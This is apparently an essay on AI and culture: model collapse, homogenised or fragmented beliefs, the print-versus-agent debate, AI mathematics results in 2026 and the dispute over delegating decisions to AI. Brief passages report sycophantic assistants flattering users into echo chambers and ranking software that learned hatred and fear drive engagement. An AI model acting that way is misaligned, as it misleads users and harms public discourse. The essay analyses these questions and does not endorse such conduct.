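*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, finding that mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. *Position* (2025), which argues that people misuse the term model collapse, attributes much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether data accumulates and how much of it stays real. The three results are compatible because they answer different questions.

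Real training data fit neither extreme. Developers still have the human text they collected before 2022, most of the web is still human writing, and developers filter what they collect. Models have kept improving as AI text has spread, and Parikh found no steady drift towards conventional answers between model generations, so the leading models show no sign of collapse yet. But general tests of ability might miss the loss of an uncommon opinion, because losing it would hardly lower a model's mathematics score.

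New human text is also less independent of AI than it used to be. Yakura and colleagues note that if people adopt a model's habits, what they write and say carries those habits into later training data, even when they write or speak without AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested one part of this loop. People judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased.

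### One audience or many small ones

Some researchers think AI could drive people's beliefs apart rather than homogenise them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns that, if everyone gets answers fitted to their own beliefs, people may lose the shared facts they need to argue productively. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that overly agreeable assistants could put each user in a personal echo chamber.

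Part of the disagreement is about how personalisation works. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) builds on models in which people repeatedly move towards the average of what they encounter, and studies when personalised assistants can preserve variety. Suppose two writers stand at 0 and 10 on a scale of style, and each moves a tenth of the way towards an assistant's suggestions.

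| Where the assistants stand | Gap between the writers after one round |
|---|---|
| Both writers share one, at 5 | 9 |
| Each writer's own is halfway between 5 and the writer | 9.5 |
| Each writer's own matches the writer exactly | 10 |
| Each writer's own is 2 points more extreme than the writer | 10.4 |

In this arithmetic, an assistant drives people further apart only if it exaggerates what they already think. If it just copies them, they stay as different as they were. Whether audiences fragment therefore depends partly on how often chatbots flatter people into stronger versions of their views.

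The evidence for convergence is better so far, but much of it concerns style. On opinions, the paper about personalised preferences cites research by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, who found nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question after people had used a model heavily, which suggests that the model was pulling writers towards the middle. By contrast, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research on AI search in which people saw more of what they already agreed with and became more polarised, even with a neutral model. People choose the questions they ask, so their views can move apart even without personalisation.

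Giving a model facts about its user may not restore much individuality. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that AI agents make people's choices less distinctive, and it tested agents that knew details such as a person's age, personality and favourite Facebook pages. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. People would then differ more from one another, but each would still hear little that challenged them.

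Audiences might also split by choosing different chatbots. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less successful at correcting them and made them less willing to use AI. If politicians repeat such warnings, their supporters may move to a chatbot they think is on their side. These chatbots could still express opposite opinions in very similar language.

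## Whether AI is a medium like print or an agent

When people change their minds after talking with a chatbot, the chatbot can be described as a medium that brought them other people's arguments or as a machine that argued with them. The comparison with print assumes the first description. A press reproduces what somebody has written, whereas an agent, meaning something that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, can add ideas and make decisions that no person made. Scholars disagree about which description fits AI, and the technology has changed considerably since most of them took their positions.

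### Language models as cultural technologies

In their 2025 article, Farrell and colleagues class large models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and library catalogues. They also class them as a social technology, like markets, bureaucracies and elections, which coordinate large numbers of people who never meet. They call it a fundamental mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, markets and language models both turn a vast amount of human knowledge into a lossy summary, one from which the original can't be recovered.

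The standard example, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a price. Suppose a bookseller has three copies of a Latin grammar and five customers, who would pay at most 12, 9, 7, 3 and 1 soldi. At a price of 5, three of them buy. In another town, five customers would pay at most 40, 20, 6, 4 and 4 soldi, and a price of 5 again sells three copies. In both towns the books go to the people willing to pay most, and no customer needs to know anything about the others. But someone who sees only the price cannot tell which town it came from, or that one customer would have paid 40.

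| System | What goes in | The summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | What buyers will pay and sellers will accept | A price | People's reasons, and harm to outsiders such as pollution |
| Election | Voters' opinions | A result | Reasons and strength of feeling |
| Bureaucracy | People's circumstances | Categories and statistics | Anything the form has no box for |
| Language model | Text and human ratings | The model's weights | Most sources and many rare cases |

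Language models lose much of the detail in their training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model's 405 billion weights take up about 0.8 terabytes in a common format, so they cannot hold most of that detail.

On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with the thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the people who rated its answers. Farrell and colleagues think we mistake the chatbot for a character because people have always used characters to pass on what they know. They describe chatbots as successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

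One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, puts the case more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi writes that language models have no beliefs or desires, cannot reason or plan, and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. Telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce text that would probably follow a description of an agent. Shalizi thinks worrying that such models will escape human control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

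Shalizi illustrates the link between AI and social institutions with a story from January 1956. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written one of the first AI programs, but their computer had not arrived, so they had people carry out the program. Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students each held an index card with one step of the program or one piece of its memory, and together they proved theorems. Simon later studied markets and government offices as systems that also process information by dividing a problem among people who each see only part of it.

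Shalizi also borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is what a society has stored in forms that others can use, such as the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet can learn it. Shalizi expects language models to give people access to intellect, including the formulas of many kinds of writing, but not to supply creative intelligence. In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi still described generative AI as a way of finding and combining information.

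### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the comparison with print is fundamentally flawed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book, while AI can do both. *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, describes AI as the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. All earlier inventions left the decisions to people. "You invent a printing press, you decide what to print," he says in Gardels's *Noema* interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

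Harari worries more about what he calls "AI bureaucrats" than about robot armies. A top tax lawyer would be helpless alone on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system, which responds to the right documents. AI systems that approve loans, mark students or choose military targets gain power in the same way, by working inside institutions that already exist. He doubts that anyone could switch such systems off once hospitals, schools and armies depended on them.

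His first real example is social media. Companies told their ranking software to keep people on the site, and by his account the software learned that hatred and fear worked best, though nobody had asked for that. The example shows that software can choose harmful means to a goal its owners set. His further claim, that these choices have endangered American democracy, has weaker support. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of by predicted interest. After three months, their political attitudes were about as polarised as other users', though the experiment cannot rule out effects that build up over many years.

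Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions is also too strong. Lenders were using credit scores to refuse loans automatically decades before ChatGPT, and markets set prices that no individual chose. His claims that AI creates ideas and that it makes decisions need separate tests, because a system could do one without the other.

### New results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether AI can create ideas, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists usually know whether a result is new.

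In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of a million points, spaced one unit apart, has about two million such pairs. Shrinking the grid so that neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart raises the number to nearly six million, because each point then has up to twelve others exactly one unit away. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than grids of this kind. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Most writing on the problem had assumed the conjecture was true, so a model that only repeated its sources would have repeated that assumption.

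On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is as many hours as one person would work in about 440 years. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, also relying heavily on AI, proved that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force.

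These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a fast search might find, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

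Shalizi's claim that language models cannot reason looks wrong after these results, at least for the systems of 2026. It is harder to refute the claim by Farrell and colleagues that models reorganise the information people have accumulated, and in doing so might find patterns invisible to any one person and connections nobody had made. A defender could say that the results are examples of this. Eisenstein gave a similar account of print, in which scholars made discoveries by comparing books that had once been in different libraries.

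Human mathematicians also combine existing results, which weakens this reply. If "reorganising" includes a proof that experts had failed to find for eighty years, it also includes most human mathematics, so the term doesn't distinguish models from intelligent people.

A defender could instead attribute the results to training. In a footnote, Shalizi observes that developers can deliberately teach a model something other than the distribution of its corpus, and thinks the possibilities are huge. Training with rewards can make a model produce answers that are almost absent from its corpus, provided that something can check them. This explains the results well, but a defender who accepts it concedes that a model trained this way is no longer just a summary of what people know. When a computer checks a proof and training strengthens whatever worked, the model learns something that no person wrote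 down.

The defenders' best reply is that people supplied the problems. Erdős posed his 80 years ago, and people chose the equations, wrote the textbooks and built the proof checkers. An AI system that decided for itself which questions were worth asking would be a bigger departure, but the 2026 results are not evidence of one because they answer questions that people had already made famous. If Buckmaster is right about the method, people contributed even more to the Navier–Stokes result.

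Shalizi's framework can also accommodate the results. In another footnote, Shalizi writes that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond any individual mind, and that he has no idea what the equivalent would be for language models, adding "Maybe we'll find out." Ten thousand programs sharing the work on a problem for 88 hours look more like Simon's family with their index cards than like one brilliant mathematician.

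The results count against the cultural account more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from a computer's checks on its answers. In religion, politics and literature, which most of the arguments about print concern, a model learns mainly from what people wrote and from raters' preferences, so "a summary of human culture" remains a fair description of its answers.

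### Systems that carry out long tasks

Harari's claim about decisions depends less on the language model than on the software around it. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. A person gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on time or money.

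Such agents now do a lot of work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said its model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code in September. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. In some cases it first found and fixed bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

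Shalizi's thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense, because it turns on the heat when the room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. A coding agent runs its program, tries another repair if a test fails, and stops when the test passes. It therefore has at least as much of a goal as a thermostat does, and it can reach that goal by steps its user never thought of. Shalizi may be right about a bare model that only continues text, but by this standard the whole system is an agent, whether or not it has beliefs or desires.

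People choose an AI agent's goal, pay for its computers and decide what it can reach, so it does not act "by itself", as Harari says it does. *The marionette theater of AI*, by the literary scholar Underwood, compares agents that have social media accounts to puppets sitting on the lap of a human patron. But a journeyman in a print shop also followed instructions and used his master's equipment, and he was not a medium. Someone who works for another person can still make decisions, so an AI is not a tool like a press just because people set its goals.

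A system can also be hard to control without being an agent. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell describes markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems that can ruin people without intending anything. He thinks industrial society has lived with such systems for two centuries. If he is right, AI could be only a social technology and still be unsafe, and Harari's worry about AI bureaucrats would apply even if Harari is wrong that AI is an agent.

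### Underwood's middle position

Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, accepts that AI is a cultural technology but thinks people underrate what that means. Writing at first echoed speech. Once people could examine language on a page, they developed forms that speech could not support, such as the index, the novel and the scientific paper. He expects AI to do something similar for culture as a whole, by letting people locate a style or way of thinking, adjust it and explore the spaces between existing ones.

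The image generator Midjourney already lets users pick one picture from each of a series of pairs until the program has worked out a style, which they can save as a code and apply more or less strongly. In 2024 Anthropic found the pattern that represented the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its models and strengthened it, and the model then turned nearly every conversation to the bridge. Underwood describes both as early curiosities, and compares himself to someone in 1470 trying to guess what printing would lead to beyond "cheaper Bibles".

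His account explains better than Harari's why the way people use AI matters. It also goes beyond Shalizi's card catalogue, since a catalogue can't produce a book in a new style. But he wrote it in 2025, and it is mostly about possibilities. He says little about agents that complete tasks, and the 2026 mathematics results came from systems searching for proofs, not from people exploring a map of culture.

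### When AI reads and selects for people

People read on one another's behalf long before AI. Villagers read pamphlets aloud to their neighbours, and fellows of the Royal Society reported on books that other members had not read. An AI assistant differs because the same model may read for millions of people at once, and far faster than they can.

Readers have limited time, but an AI assistant can read every pamphlet for them. A pamphlet's ideas then reach those readers only if the assistant passes them on. This gives whoever trains the assistant some of the power a bookseller had in choosing which books to stock, and the assistant's summaries don't list what they leave out.

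Farrell and Shalizi have since extended the cultural-technology argument to government offices, where these omissions may matter most. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who warns that software is good at grouping public comments into familiar themes but bad at spotting the rare comment that tells officials something new. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 comments on a proposed rule, and ten of them describe a danger nobody in the ministry knew about. A summary that lists only points made by at least 1% of commenters will leave the danger out.

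That loss depends partly on what officials ask the model for. Reading every comment at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Suppose they instead ask the model to flag unusual comments, and it catches eight of the ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. Reading the roughly 208 flagged comments would take about seven hours. The model's tendency to favour common ideas makes its summary risky, but it can also help people find the exceptions if someone thinks to ask for them.

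Writers will also adapt when AI models read their work. Local officials in China already adjust their statistics to please their superiors, and Farrell and Shalizi expect them to shape their reports for a model in the same way. Print could mislead readers too, but an author had to persuade many different people, whereas someone who learns what one widely used model responds to can reuse the trick wherever that model is used.

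The history of print is still useful for questions about who controls the channel and who checks what passes through it, but less so once the channel also chooses and acts. When the authorities hanged a printer in 1664, it was clear whom they held responsible for his book. When an AI agent selects sources, writes a report and sends it, the user may not have read the report and the developer will not have seen it. Courts can still hold the user or the company liable, as they hold employers liable for their staff, but that is a comparison with employment, not publishing.

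### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much they wanted AI to decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, describes a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths, and they think the same will hold for curing diseases and preventing disasters.

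Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and that AI systems would one day direct human researchers. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

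Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He would not let AI govern, but he thinks more autonomy is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, in the words of *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

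These statements are weak evidence of what any company will do. All four men run businesses that sell increasingly autonomous AI, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash.

The dispute supports Harari on one point, because popes and kings argued about who could use a press but never had to decide how much authority to give it. But it also fits the part of Farrell and colleagues' thesis about bureaucracies. Many countries let a central bank set interest rates because its experts are likely to do it better than politicians, while parliaments keep the power to change the bank's goals and replace its governors. Delegating to AI raises similar questions about who sets the goals and who can take the authority back.

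The argument from self-driving cars works because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and deaths are easy to count. Farrell and Shalizi point out that much of government means choosing between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. American relief officials in the 1930s, for example, had to weigh reviving the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. A better safety record would not show that an AI system should make that kind of choice.

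Underwood also argues that important decisions need independent people, who can disagree with each other and cannot edit or delete each other. Two copies of one model do not meet that condition, and even models from different companies give more similar answers than people do.

Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing is reasonable but hard to apply. Sending an ambulance is a task, but when there are two emergencies and one ambulance, the same software decides who waits. Similarly, an official may formally decide every benefits claim while a model reads the files and recommends an answer. If the official has eight minutes for each case and overturns one recommendation in a hundred, the model is making most of the decisions, unless officials agree with it because it is right that often. An agency could test this by having officials decide a random sample of cases without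 seeing the recommendation and comparing the results.
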